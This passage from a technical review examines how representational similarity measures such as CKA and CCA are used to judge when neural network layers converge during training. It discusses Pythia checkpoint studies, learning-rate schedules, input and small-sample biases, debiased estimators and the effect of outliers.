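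A fifth of the way through training, the average similarity score in the model with 2.8 billion parameters was 0.8 for the MLPs and 0.7 for attention, compared with around 0.5 in the models with 70 and 160 million parameters. The larger models also approached their final state more steadily. At every size, earlier layers converged faster than later ones. The larger models had higher averages because more of their later layers converged early, while the small models' layers reached their final state only towards the end of training.

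Bottom-up order therefore appears in these Transformers across a wide range of sizes. Recording sublayer outputs also removes the overlap between neighbouring layers that weakened the evidence from residual networks. But it doesn't remove inherited changes, because each sublayer's input still includes the outputs of all the layers below.

### Effective rank

Diehl Martinez and colleagues looked for an explanation of the slower convergence in the weights. For each sublayer, they took the matrix that writes to the residual stream and calculated its effective rank, which measures how many directions the matrix really uses. If σ₁, σ₂, … are its singular values and pₖ is σₖ divided by their sum, then

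effective rank = exp( −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ )

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of their sum and the other three for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. Dividing the effective rank by the number of hidden dimensions makes it comparable across models of different sizes.

The larger models used a slightly larger fraction of their dimensions, and this fraction stabilised early in training. In the smaller models, it tended to keep falling in the later layers. Changes in earlier layers carry through to the activations of later layers but not to their weights, so some of the change late in training in the smaller models' later layers probably originated in those layers.

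Diehl Martinez and colleagues tested the link with convergence by classifying each model's layers in two ways. A layer converged early if its CKA score reached 0.45 within the first 10% of training. A layer had a high rank if it used at least 95% of its dimensions at the end of training. They applied a similar rule to the gradients, with a threshold that depended on the model. The table gives the correlation between the two classifications, where 1 means they agree for every layer and 0 means they are unrelated.

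| Model size | Layers | Peak learning rate | Attention weights | Attention gradients | MLP weights | MLP gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70M | 6 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 160M | 12 | 0.0006 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 410M | 24 | 0.0003 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 0.0002 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 0.00016 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

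The perfect correlations in the smallest model are based on only six layers. Depth could also explain much of the pattern, since later layers in small models converge late and lose rank. Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe the link as purely correlational and propose testing whether raising the effective rank directly speeds up convergence.

### What the learning rate does to the curves

The learning rates in the table offer a different explanation for the gap between small and large models. The 70-million-parameter model's peak learning rate was more than six times that of the largest one. A higher learning rate means larger steps, which make activations fluctuate more, and the fluctuations die down only as the learning rate falls. All the Pythia models used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate warms up and then falls along half a cosine wave for the rest of the run.

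Such a schedule can make a layer look settled when it has learned nothing. The next table gives linear CKA between a layer during training and its final state when its neurons drift at random, like the single neuron in the previous section, in steps proportional to the learning rate. The values hold for many neurons and inputs, and a cosine schedule that falls to zero without warm-up.

| Training completed | Share of the total learning rate still to come (cosine) | CKA, constant learning rate | CKA, cosine schedule |
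| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 61% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 18% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 1.3% | 0.80 | 0.999 |

With the cosine schedule, the drifting layer seems almost finished by the middle of the run. The last fifth of training can barely change it because the steps are small. If the schedule stops at a tenth of the peak learning rate instead of zero, the score at 20% of training is still 0.47.

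The small Pythia models' score of around 0.5 is therefore no higher than aimless drift would produce, so it is not evidence that their layers had begun to settle by then. The largest model scored higher. In the same simplified setting, scores of 0.7 and 0.8 would mean that between 40% and 60% of the layer's final variance was in place from the start and the rest was drifting. Such a layer would be much less settled than the paper suggests when it describes nearly all layers as stabilising within the first 20% of training. These figures are only a rough guide, because real layers differ from the simplified setting in many ways, such as having activations concentrated in a few directions. Training two models of the same size with different learning rates would show how much of the gap between the small and largest models is due to size.

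The schedule lowers the learning rate for all layers at once, so it cannot explain the order of the layers unless something else differs between them, such as drift in lower layers also carrying over to the layers above.

The same drift model casts doubt on another way of estimating when a model learns something. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested when Pythia models start to prefer correct word forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love". This preference began to emerge by about 100 million training tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. They also measured the cosine similarity between words' embeddings at each checkpoint and at the final one. Cosine similarity compares activations neuron by neuron, so it is affected by rotations that leave CKA unchanged. It began to climb well after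 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. They conclude that models master word forms before meanings.

Under a cosine learning-rate schedule over Pythia's 286 billion tokens, randomly drifting embeddings would have a cosine similarity to their final state of about 0.10 at 1 billion tokens, 0.31 at 10 billion and 0.88 at 100 billion. On a logarithmic axis, this curve appears to start flat, rise suddenly and then plateau, at about the times the study reports. Random drift could therefore explain the timing without the model learning meanings at any particular moment. The finding that correct word forms come before stable embeddings is more secure, and it shows that a model can make good use of embeddings that are still changing.

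Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, compared checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Their method, which uses neither CKA nor CCA, summarises how a model's embeddings of words in example sentences cluster, then tests how much two such summaries differ. During the main stage of pretraining, this cluster structure followed a general trend but varied erratically between checkpoints. In a shorter stage that followed, the learning rate fell linearly to zero. The developers ran this stage three times to produce three models for averaging. The checkpoints had dissimilar structures while the learning rate was high, and the structures converged as it approached zero.

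The drift model predicts this, but learning could also have finished during the same stage. A controlled test would start two runs from the same checkpoint, lower the learning rate in only one, and give both the same data. Ashoff and Rodu worked with checkpoints the developers had already released, so they could not make that comparison.

### Which tokens to compare

The rows of the activation matrix also need a decision. Saphra and Lopez used every token in a test corpus. Other studies average a text's tokens into one row, or keep only the last token or a chosen word. In a model that reads from left to right, the last token is the only one that can draw on the whole text. The first token can draw on nothing but itself, so it has the same activations in every text that begins the same way. (In some models its activations are also extremely large, which can distort CKA.)

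Averaging activations over the tokens in each text can greatly change the measured similarity. Suppose each token's activations combine a component shared by the whole text, with variance 1, and a component specific to the token, with variance 9. Between two checkpoints, the shared component stays the same and the specific one changes entirely. Linear CKA over individual tokens is then 0.01. If the researcher first averages 100 tokens per text, most of the specific component cancels out, and CKA is 0.84. A study that averages tokens could therefore conclude that a layer is stable even though its representations of individual words have changed greatly. Averaging is suitable for studying whole documents, but studying grammar requires individual tokens.

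In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four 14-layer Transformers on about 100 billion tokens, three of them after a preliminary phase on artificial data such as logical derivations. They used CKA to compare the layers within each checkpoint, based on the representations of the last token of 15,000 texts. At first, all the layers of a model were very similar. As training continued, they separated into distinct blocks, most clearly in the model that had started with logic.

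In Saphra and Lopez's study, by contrast, LSTM layers became more similar to each other during training. The residual stream may explain the difference, although the two studies also used different measures. Early in training, the stream passes much the same vector through every Transformer layer, and the layers' representations can diverge only as each layer learns to add something different. A layer from an early checkpoint may therefore resemble several layers of the finished model about equally.

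### When training continues

Comparing separate continuations of a trained model can show whether layers that have settled change again with further training. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) made this comparison with English and French encoders, Transformers that read a text in both directions and usually learn by filling in masked words. They continued training the encoders on biomedical text. One version filled in masked words throughout, while the other temporarily switched to predicting the next word, then returned to masked words for a final phase. In the smaller French model, this detour raised the average score on eight biomedical tasks from 58.9 to 61.6.

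Touchent and de la Clergerie computed linear CKA between the detour and ordinary versions to see which layers the detour had changed. They used one averaged row for each of 500 texts and reported divergence as 1 − CKA. To measure how much runs diverge by chance, they also compared two ordinary runs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in which words were randomly masked and which neurons were randomly switched off. The divergence was 49.7% between these two runs and 56.5% between the detour and ordinary versions.

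Chance alone therefore brought CKA down to about 0.5, so a layer can score low on a similarity-to-final curve and still be about as good as another layer that training might have reached. The exact figure comes from a single pair of runs and may not apply to other models.

The chance differences varied by layer. In the middle and upper layers, both comparisons showed heavy divergence of about the same size. In the lowest eight of the 22 layers, the detour caused between 5 and 44 times as much divergence as chance did. Such ratios can be large simply because the divergence due to chance is small. But if the overall figures are averages across layers and the whole difference comes from those eight layers, the detour added an average of about 19 percentage points of divergence to each of them.

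Touchent and de la Clergerie then froze groups of layers to test whether these changes mattered:

| Layers frozen | Phase | Average task score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 61.6 |
| Lowest eight (0–7) | Next-word prediction | 59.3 |
| Middle seven (8–14) | Next-word prediction | 61.2 |
| Lowest eight (0–7) | Return to masked words | 61.2 |

Freezing the lowest layers during the detour removed most of the benefit, while freezing the middle layers made little difference. But copying the changed low layers into the ordinary version lowered its score on the one task tested from 32.8 to 31.9, probably because its upper layers had adapted to the low layers they trained with.

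With an unchanged objective, the lowest layers hardly differed between runs. They may have already settled, but differences that accumulate with depth would produce the same pattern. When the objective changed, those layers changed too, and the changes were necessary. Layers that have settled for one objective and dataset may therefore not be settled for another, and freezing the lower layers early assumes that neither will change. The low-layer changes also persisted after training returned to masked words, even when that phase lasted as long as training on the other objective. But the learning rate fell throughout the phase, so later training was progressively less able to reverse them.

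Fine-tuning, in which a model trains briefly on a narrow task, tends to affect the upper layers. Touchent and de la Clergerie cite a 2020 study in which Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly changed the top layers of BERT, an earlier encoder. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) asked in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* whether mixing specialised data into pretraining reduces this change. They trained models with the Pythia architecture on web text, added code to the mix for some, and then fine-tuned them all on code. They used linear CKA to compare each model before and after fine-tuning.

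The final layer changed less in the models that had already seen code. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of model were very similar. The differences were clear when Liu and colleagues used programming problems as inputs and less pronounced with ordinary web text, so the result is more about how the models represent code than about how stable the layer is in general. It also covers only a few points in training, so it gives no evidence about which layers settle first during pretraining.

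Liu and colleagues also found that a mixture with 80% code worked best when introduced early in pretraining but did worse than a 10% mixture when introduced after 105 billion of the 128 billion tokens. They suggest that the model had by then lost some of its ability to adapt. However, the effect of the learning rate can easily be mistaken for a property of the representations. These models also trained with a cosine schedule, and if it fell to zero, the learning rate would have been 8% of its peak by that point. Smaller steps alone would make adaptation harder, though they do not explain why more code was worse than less.

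### From similarity scores to individual features

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used a similarity score only to choose which checkpoints to examine. For three models with about a billion parameters each, they calculated the cosine similarity between the middle layer's outputs at different checkpoints and plotted it alongside accuracy on tests of subject–verb agreement. For Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, the tests came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar.

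Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, Pythia-1B's accuracy on agreement rose from near chance to over 90%, and its activations changed sharply over the same period. Accuracy then stayed stable for the remaining 98.6% of training. In OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion. BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, showed a similar pattern after 55 billion tokens. Agreement is a narrow skill, so the later changes in activations may have supported other skills. Still, anyone using a curve of similarity to the final checkpoint to date when OLMo-1B learned agreement would have placed it far too late.

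Cosine similarity could show that the activations had changed but not what had changed in them, so Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders, small networks that describe the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. Each checkpoint has its own weights for converting activations into features and back, and a penalty keeps the number of active features low. The shared list, which has 16,384 features here, lets researchers follow the same feature from one checkpoint to another.

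They then estimated how much removing each feature at each checkpoint would harm the model's choice of the correct verb, and divided these effects by their total across the checkpoints. The table shows some of the shares for Pythia-1B at the 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion token checkpoints.

| What the feature responds to | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
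| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

Early features tended to respond to particular word pieces, and later ones to broader grammatical categories. The shares are relative, so a feature can have a large share at a checkpoint but little effect at any of them. Bayazit and colleagues reduced this problem by examining only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. The crosscoder is also a trained model, and it may sometimes split one feature into several or merge features that are separate in the language model. The feature for "man" was important at 1 billion tokens, hardly important at 4 billion and important again at the end. If this reflects the language model rather than the crosscoder, part of the early representation disappeared and returned. An average over the whole layer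 could easily miss that change.

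## High scores from input structure, architecture and small samples

A similarity score averaged over a whole layer can hide a change, and it can also be high for reasons other than training. The first point of a similarity-to-final curve compares the untrained network with the finished one. If the final representation came entirely from training, that point should be near zero. In layers near the input it can be high, and a layer that starts high will seem to settle early. The network's architecture, similarities among the inputs and a shortage of examples can all raise the score.

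### Similar inputs give similar activations

A random layer tends to keep similar inputs close together, because two photographs that differ in only a few pixels produce nearly the same weighted sum in any neuron. In a linear layer with p neurons, if the weights in W are independent with mean zero and variance 1/p, the expected Gram matrix of the outputs, (XW)(XW)ᵀ, is XXᵀ, the Gram matrix of the inputs. Wide layers stay close to this expectation, so two of them with independent random weights have nearly the same Gram matrix and a CKA close to 1.

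*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compares a network trained to classify CIFAR-10 with one trained to memorize random labels for the same images and one left untrained. In the early layers, the first network had relatively high CKA with each of the other two, on average over five random seeds, even though the filters in the first two layers looked completely different in all three networks.

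The filters' appearance is weak evidence on its own, because rotating a layer's filters into one another changes how they all look but not the Gram matrix of the layer's weighted sums. Davari and colleagues have better evidence from linear classifiers trained on each layer's activations. Those results also indicated that the three networks' early features were not equally useful.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), Cui, Kumar and colleagues treat the similarity between inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things agree without either affecting the other. Their opening example uses CKA to compare first layers within two pairs of ResNet-18s. One pair is a network trained on ImageNet and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They made the other pair by adding different random noise to every weight of the ImageNet network. CKA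 was 0.95 for the trained pair and 0.99 for the noisy pair.

Their correction works on the Gram matrices. K⁰ is the Gram matrix of the raw inputs and K that of a layer. A linear regression finds the multiple of K⁰ that best fits K, and the researcher subtracts it:

α = Σᵢⱼ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²

corrected K = K − αK⁰

The result may have negative eigenvalues, which a Gram matrix cannot have, so Cui and colleagues remove them and rescale what is left before computing CKA. With this correction, the trained pair scored 0.72 and the noisy pair 0.43.

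The correction lowers a score more when both layers closely resemble the input. Suppose two layers have a CKA of 0.95 with each other. Before the eigenvalue step, the corrected score is 0.15 if each layer has a CKA of 0.97 with the raw images, but 0.90 if each has a CKA of only 0.70 with them.

The opening example used only 20 images, few enough to inflate CKA by themselves. The noisy networks also shared the ImageNet weights underneath the noise, although noise with a standard deviation of 1 probably swamped them. In a larger and more convincing experiment, Cui and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and compared each with the ImageNet network, block by block. They counted how many pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. They made the random networks either by adding much stronger noise to the ImageNet weights or by shuffling the weights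 within each layer.

| Block | CKA, noisy networks | CKA, shuffled weights | Corrected CKA, noisy networks | Corrected CKA, shuffled weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary CKA did not distinguish trained pairs from noisy ones in the third and fourth blocks, but the corrected version did. Neither version worked from the fifth block on. Cui and colleagues suspect that networks trained on such different sets of photographs have little in common at that depth. They also suggest that the effect of the inputs on deep layers may be too complicated to subtract.

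They also compared a network with a later version of itself, which is closer to a checkpoint study. They fine-tuned the multilingual language model XLM-RoBERTa on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentences, and measured each language's distance from English by how easily a classifier could tell the two apart. They expected more distant languages to change the model more. The rank correlation between closeness to English and similarity to the original model was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the correction. The test covers only four languages and assumes that more distant languages do change the model more.

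In a study of training, the correction can remove too much. If a layer learns to preserve certain similarities between images because the task requires them, the regression subtracts those along with the ones any random layer would keep. Cui and colleagues also tried subtracting the Gram matrix of the layer below instead of that of the raw inputs. This helped in the deeper blocks, and it seems suited to measuring what each layer adds. But they warn that it discards what all the earlier layers contributed, so the score eventually stops reflecting how the network behaves.

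### Too few examples

When a layer has many neurons and the researcher uses few inputs, chance alone gives even unrelated representations CCA and CKA scores well above zero. This happens long before the extreme case described by the width theorem, where every CCA score is 1.

The chance value of mean squared CCA follows from the sum of squared overlaps that Kornblith and colleagues derived, which Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) also use in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*. Two unrelated directions in a space of n − 1 dimensions have an expected squared correlation of 1/(n − 1). Mean squared CCA between two layers of p neurons is the sum of p² such squared correlations divided by p, so its chance value is p/(n − 1).

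Linear CKA can give unrelated representations a high score when there are few examples relative to neurons, because of the diagonal of the Gram matrix. If each representation has p independent neurons with variance 1, measured on n examples, each diagonal entry is about p, because it is an example's dot product with itself. The other entries are randomly positive or negative, with a typical size of √p. CKA multiplies the two Gram matrices entry by entry and sums the products. The off-diagonal products roughly cancel, but the n diagonal products are all positive and add up to about np². The same sum for either matrix with itself is about np² + n²p. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a CKA score of about p/(n + p).

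| Neurons (p) | Examples (n) | Mean squared CCA by chance | Standard linear CKA by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 512 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 500 | 1 | 0.89 |

These values are for independent Gaussian activations in which every direction is equally strong. Real layers usually have a few dominant directions, and this lowers the chance value of CKA considerably. If one shuffles the rows of one centered representation, so that its activations no longer belong to the right inputs, the expected CKA is exactly √(γₓγᵧ)/(n − 1). Here γ is the participation ratio, a count of how many directions effectively carry the variance:

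γ = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

The participation ratio equals p when all p variances are the same. For a layer with 100 directions whose singular values fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it is 2.5. With 1,000 examples, the chance value of CKA for that layer is 0.0025, while that of CCA is still 0.10 because CCA gives weak directions as much weight as strong ones. The figures in the table are therefore close to a worst case for CKA but not for CCA.

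The usual remedy is an unbiased estimator of HSIC that Song and colleagues derived. It never multiplies an example's entry with itself. If K̃ and L̃ are the uncentered Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and 1 is a column of n ones, the estimate is

HSICᵤ = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2) ] / ( n(n − 3) )

The first term compares the two matrices pair by pair. The other two handle centering, again without using any example twice in one product. Using this estimate in all three places in the CKA formula gives debiased CKA. It still has some bias, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased, but its values for unrelated representations scatter around zero and can be slightly negative.

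Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested standard and debiased CKA by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 examples and 1,024 neurons with other random matrices with 10 to 250,000 neurons. The approximation they cite for standard CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. Debiased CKA stayed near zero.

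Murphy and colleagues then compared layers of two image networks with brain recordings from people viewing the same pictures. Standard CKA rose from the lower layers to the higher ones, and it rose in the same way after they shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one. A trend across layers can therefore come entirely from the shapes of the matrices. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings. With the correct pairing, it was slightly positive for brain scans (fMRI) and zero for magnetic recordings (MEG).

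Shuffling also gives a correction that works for any measure, including CCA. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffle the rows of one representation 200 times and take roughly the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. They applied this correction to the claim that vision and language models grow more alike as they improve. The evidence came from 1,024 pairs of images and captions, and some models had eight times as many neurons as there were pairs. After calibration, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with the vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure based only on whether two models agree on each example's nearest neighbours.

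Reporting only the best match among many layers inflates the score further, because the highest of many chance scores is above their average. Researchers looking for the layer of the finished network that most resembles a half-trained layer should therefore repeat the whole search on every shuffled copy.

The number of rows can also overstate the number of independent examples. Gröger and colleagues point out that their guarantees fail when examples come in groups, such as tokens from one document or neighbouring patches of one image. Shuffling single rows breaks up these groups and makes the chance level look too low, whereas shuffling whole documents or images keeps them intact. The unbiased estimator does not solve this problem because it also requires independent examples.

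In a convolutional network, counting grid positions as neurons favours a bottom-up order because it makes the lower layers the widest. Averaging each channel over all positions has the opposite effect, because the upper layers usually have more channels. With 1,000 images, and if all directions were equally strong, the score would start at about 0.34 for an upper layer with 512 channels and about 0.06 for a lower layer with 64.

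### Too few neurons

Neuroscientists can also get scores that are too low, because they can record only some of the neurons in a brain region. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a researcher samples Q neurons from each of two populations with participation ratio γ, the expected debiased CKA is roughly the true value divided by 1 + (γ − 1)/Q. With 200 neurons from each and 300 equally strong dimensions, two perfectly aligned populations score about 0.40.

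The bias comes from the denominator of CKA, which compares each sample of neurons with itself. The products of a neuron with itself are always positive, as are the diagonal entries of the Gram matrix. Chun and colleagues therefore derive an estimator that leaves out both these products and those that repeat an example. Kang and colleagues explain the same drop in the score through principal components. With few neurons, only the strongest components of the sample point in nearly the same direction as those of the whole population, while the weaker ones are mixtures of the population's components. They correct for this by estimating the true overlaps, assuming that the variances fall off as a power law.

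Researchers who study artificial networks can normally record every neuron, so they don't need either correction. The problem returns if they keep a random subset of neurons to save memory. With a different subset at each checkpoint, even a layer that had stopped changing would score below 1. Using the same subset throughout avoids that, but each neuron's product with itself then affects the numerator too, so the simple formula no longer applies.

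The formula also shows how width affects untrained networks, because the neurons of a random linear layer are a random sample of all possible weighted sums of the input. If the inputs have a participation ratio of 10, the expected CKA between two random layers is about 0.88 when each has 64 neurons and about 0.98 when each has 512. Widening a network can therefore raise the CKA at the start of its curves without changing what the network learns.

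### Untrained language models

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report that untrained language models can be more alike than trained ones. They gave 800 problems from four benchmarks to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each of the 91 pairs of models, they computed standard linear CKA from the activations at the last token of each problem. The average CKA was 0.864 between randomly initialized models and 0.612 between trained ones. They conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their architecture and that training makes the models less similar.

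Models of this size commonly have 1,500 to 5,000 neurons per layer. With 800 examples and independent activations, the chance value of standard CKA would be 0.66 at a width of 1,536 and 0.84 at 4,096. The preprint includes neither debiased CKA nor a shuffled control for this comparison, so its CKA score of 0.864 is hard to interpret.

But a second result in the preprint shows that the agreement is not all chance. Usama and Chang also measured how often two models agree on a problem's five nearest neighbours among the 800. Gröger and colleagues prove that the chance value of this kind of overlap is k/(n − 1), which here is 0.6%. The untrained models reached 59% and the trained ones 44%. (The preprint elsewhere gives identical overlaps for five neighbours and for ten, so at least some of these figures may contain a mistake.)

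The untrained models therefore seem to represent the same problems as similar, and their inputs are a likely reason. The four benchmarks have different formats, which even a random network might distinguish. If the formats formed equally distant clusters that accounted for half the variance, and the rest lay in a thousand directions that differed between models, linear CKA would exceed 0.99. Clusters alone would not explain the shared neighbours, since picking five at random from the 200 problems in the same benchmark gives an overlap of only 2.5%. Shared words or similar lengths could explain the additional overlap. The architecture would still matter, because it determines how the words of a problem combine at the last token, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the text.

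Whether training makes models less similar depends on the layers compared. The same preprint gives a CKA of 0.944 between trained models in the middle layers, which is higher than the untrained average, and 0.274 in the layers after the models' answer is determined. It does not state which layers the averages of 0.864 and 0.612 cover.

Its value of 0.000 for the embedding layer is also odd, because standard CKA on 800 examples should be well above zero even for unrelated vectors this wide. Usama and Chang attribute the value to the models' different vocabularies, but a more likely explanation is that every prompt ended with the same token. All the rows would then be identical, centering would reduce them to zero, and CKA would be undefined.

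The experiment shows that an untrained network is a necessary control, because without the untrained models a reader would probably have credited all of the 0.612 to training. Since it compares different models, it does not measure how similar one network is to its own starting point.

### Rescaling the similarity-to-final curve

Layers that converge at the same rate can reach a fixed threshold at different times if their curves start at different heights. Rescaling the curves corrects for this:

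r(t) = (s(t) − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

Here s(t) is the similarity at time t and s₀ is a baseline. If the baseline is the starting value, a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 in a lower layer and a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 in an upper layer both give 0.5. Gröger and colleagues' calibrated score has the same form, with τ as the baseline. A study of training can choose from at least three baselines, which remove different contributions to the score.

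| Baseline (s₀) | What it removes |
| --- | --- |
| The final layer compared with a row-shuffled copy of itself | Chance agreement from too few examples |
| The final layer compared with the same layer of a newly initialized network | Chance agreement, plus what the inputs and architecture produce in any untrained network |
| The final layer compared with the same layer at step 0 of its own run | All of these, plus whatever survives of the run's own random starting weights |

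Rescaling every curve to start at 0 and end at 1 would remove any head start that lower layers had in the original layer-order results. Diehl Martinez and colleagues used a fixed CKA threshold of 0.45 in their rule for early convergence in the Pythia models, and a layer could pass it at step 0, before learning anything. Their checkpoints include step 0, so they could apply the rule to rescaled curves.

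The first saved checkpoint has to come before any training. If a study first saves the network after one epoch, s₀ already includes that epoch's learning, so rescaling understates learning most in the layers that learned fastest. A rescaled curve can also go below zero if a layer moves away from its final state early in training before moving back, as the weights of some ResNet-50s did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

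Rescaling magnifies measurement error more as s₀ approaches 1. An error of 0.01 in the similarity becomes 0.0125 after rescaling if the layer started at 0.2, and 0.2 if it started at 0.95. The rescaled curves for the lowest layers may therefore be too noisy to place in order, and the claim of bottom-up convergence is mostly about these layers. Repeating the training run or resampling the inputs several times would show how large the error is.

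A more serious assumption is that equal rescaled scores mean equal progress. This holds when, for example, a layer has one direction that never changes and a second that starts out unrelated to its final form but keeps the same variance throughout training. The rescaled CKA then equals the squared correlation between the second direction at the current checkpoint and its final form, however strong the unchanging direction is.

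The equality no longer holds if the learned direction grows in variance instead of changing its pattern. The next table shows both layers when that variance has reached 0.5, halfway in its growth from 0 to 1. The layers differ only in the variance of the direction present from the start, which is 2 in the lower layer and 0.5 in the upper one.

| | CKA with final state at step 0 | CKA with final state now | Rescaled |
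| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower layer | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Upper layer | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The lower layer is ahead on the raw scores and the upper layer is ahead on the rescaled scores, although both have learned exactly the same amount. A bottom-up order that appears in both the raw and the rescaled curves is less likely to be an effect of where the layers started. It could still come from changes that the upper layers inherit from the lower ones, because rescaling corrects only for the starting point.

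## How a few examples or directions can decide a CKA score

A similarity-to-final curve, rescaled or not, can depend on a few examples or directions. Linear CKA multiplies two Gram matrices entry by entry and sums the products. If an example lies ten times as far from the average as the others at both checkpoints, its diagonal entry is 100 times as large as theirs in each matrix, so the product of its two entries is 10,000 times as large. A few such examples can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones, as the strong direction outweighed the weak one in the two-direction example.

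### When some of the examples move

Davari and colleagues proved how far CKA can fall when part of a representation shifts and the rest stays where it is. They divide the examples of a centered representation X into two groups. The group S stays in place, and every example in the other group moves a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the changed representation approaches

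ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖² over all examples) × √γ

| Factor | What it measures | When it is small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ρ/(1 − ρ) | ρ is the share of examples that stay in place | Few examples stay |
| ‖mean of S‖² / mean of ‖x‖² | How far the centre of S lies from the overall centre, relative to a typical example | S resembles a random sample |
| √γ | γ is the participation ratio of X | A few directions carry most of the variance |

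The first two factors multiply to the share of X's variance that lies between the two groups. After a very long move, the changed Gram matrix reflects little except which group each example belongs to, so CKA measures only how much the original representation already depended on that grouping. The limit is therefore the same whichever group moves. The second factor is small when the groups differed little before the move. Davari and colleagues expect it to be small because training usually penalizes large weights, but it is a ratio, so shrinking all the activations would not change it.

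The limit does not depend on the direction of the move. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to that direction, the move does not change anything the network computes afterwards.

The theorem also covers a single outlier. Suppose that one of 10,000 examples, originally of typical length, moves and that γ is 25. It doesn't matter which group moves, so S can be the outlier alone. The factors are then 1/9,999, 1 and 5, and the limiting CKA is about 0.0005. This is also the chance value for an unrelated representation that varies in only one direction. The same change has little effect on CCA. In a layer with 512 linearly independent neurons and plenty of examples, moving any group of examples in one direction leaves at least 511 of the 512 canonical correlations at exactly 1.

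The outlier has to move far before CKA gets close to this limit. If it moves in a direction the layer did not use before, CKA is still about 0.7 when the outlier is 45 typical lengths away, and about 0.2 at 100. With more examples, it has to move even farther. An ordinary photograph is unlikely to end up that far out, but some tokens in Transformers do.

Moving a large group of points changes CKA at much shorter distances. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a cube with 1,000 dimensions and sides of length 1, and 10,000 more from an identical cube centred 1.1 away along one axis. They then moved the second cube in a random direction. No distance within either cube changed, and the two remained separate. Yet CKA soon fell below 0.2 with the linear kernel and with RBF kernels whose bandwidths were 0.5 and 1 times the median distance. For the linear kernel, the theorem gives a limit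 of 0.11, and a move of 10 brings the score to about 0.2, though two random points in the same cube are typically 13 apart. The score did not change with an RBF bandwidth of 0.2 times the median, but that bandwidth was also worse at matching layers in Kornblith and colleagues' test.

They repeated the test on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using its last hidden layer and 10,000 training images. They fitted linear boundaries between the classes and moved all the images of one class in a direction that crossed none of these boundaries. CKA quickly dropped to about zero, although one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but the image had to move much farther.

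If a network pushed one class away from the others late in training and changed nothing else, every earlier checkpoint would have a low CKA similarity to the final one. The similarity curve would rise steeply at that point, as if the whole layer had reorganised, even though only the distance between one class and the rest had changed.

### Networks trained to have a chosen CKA map

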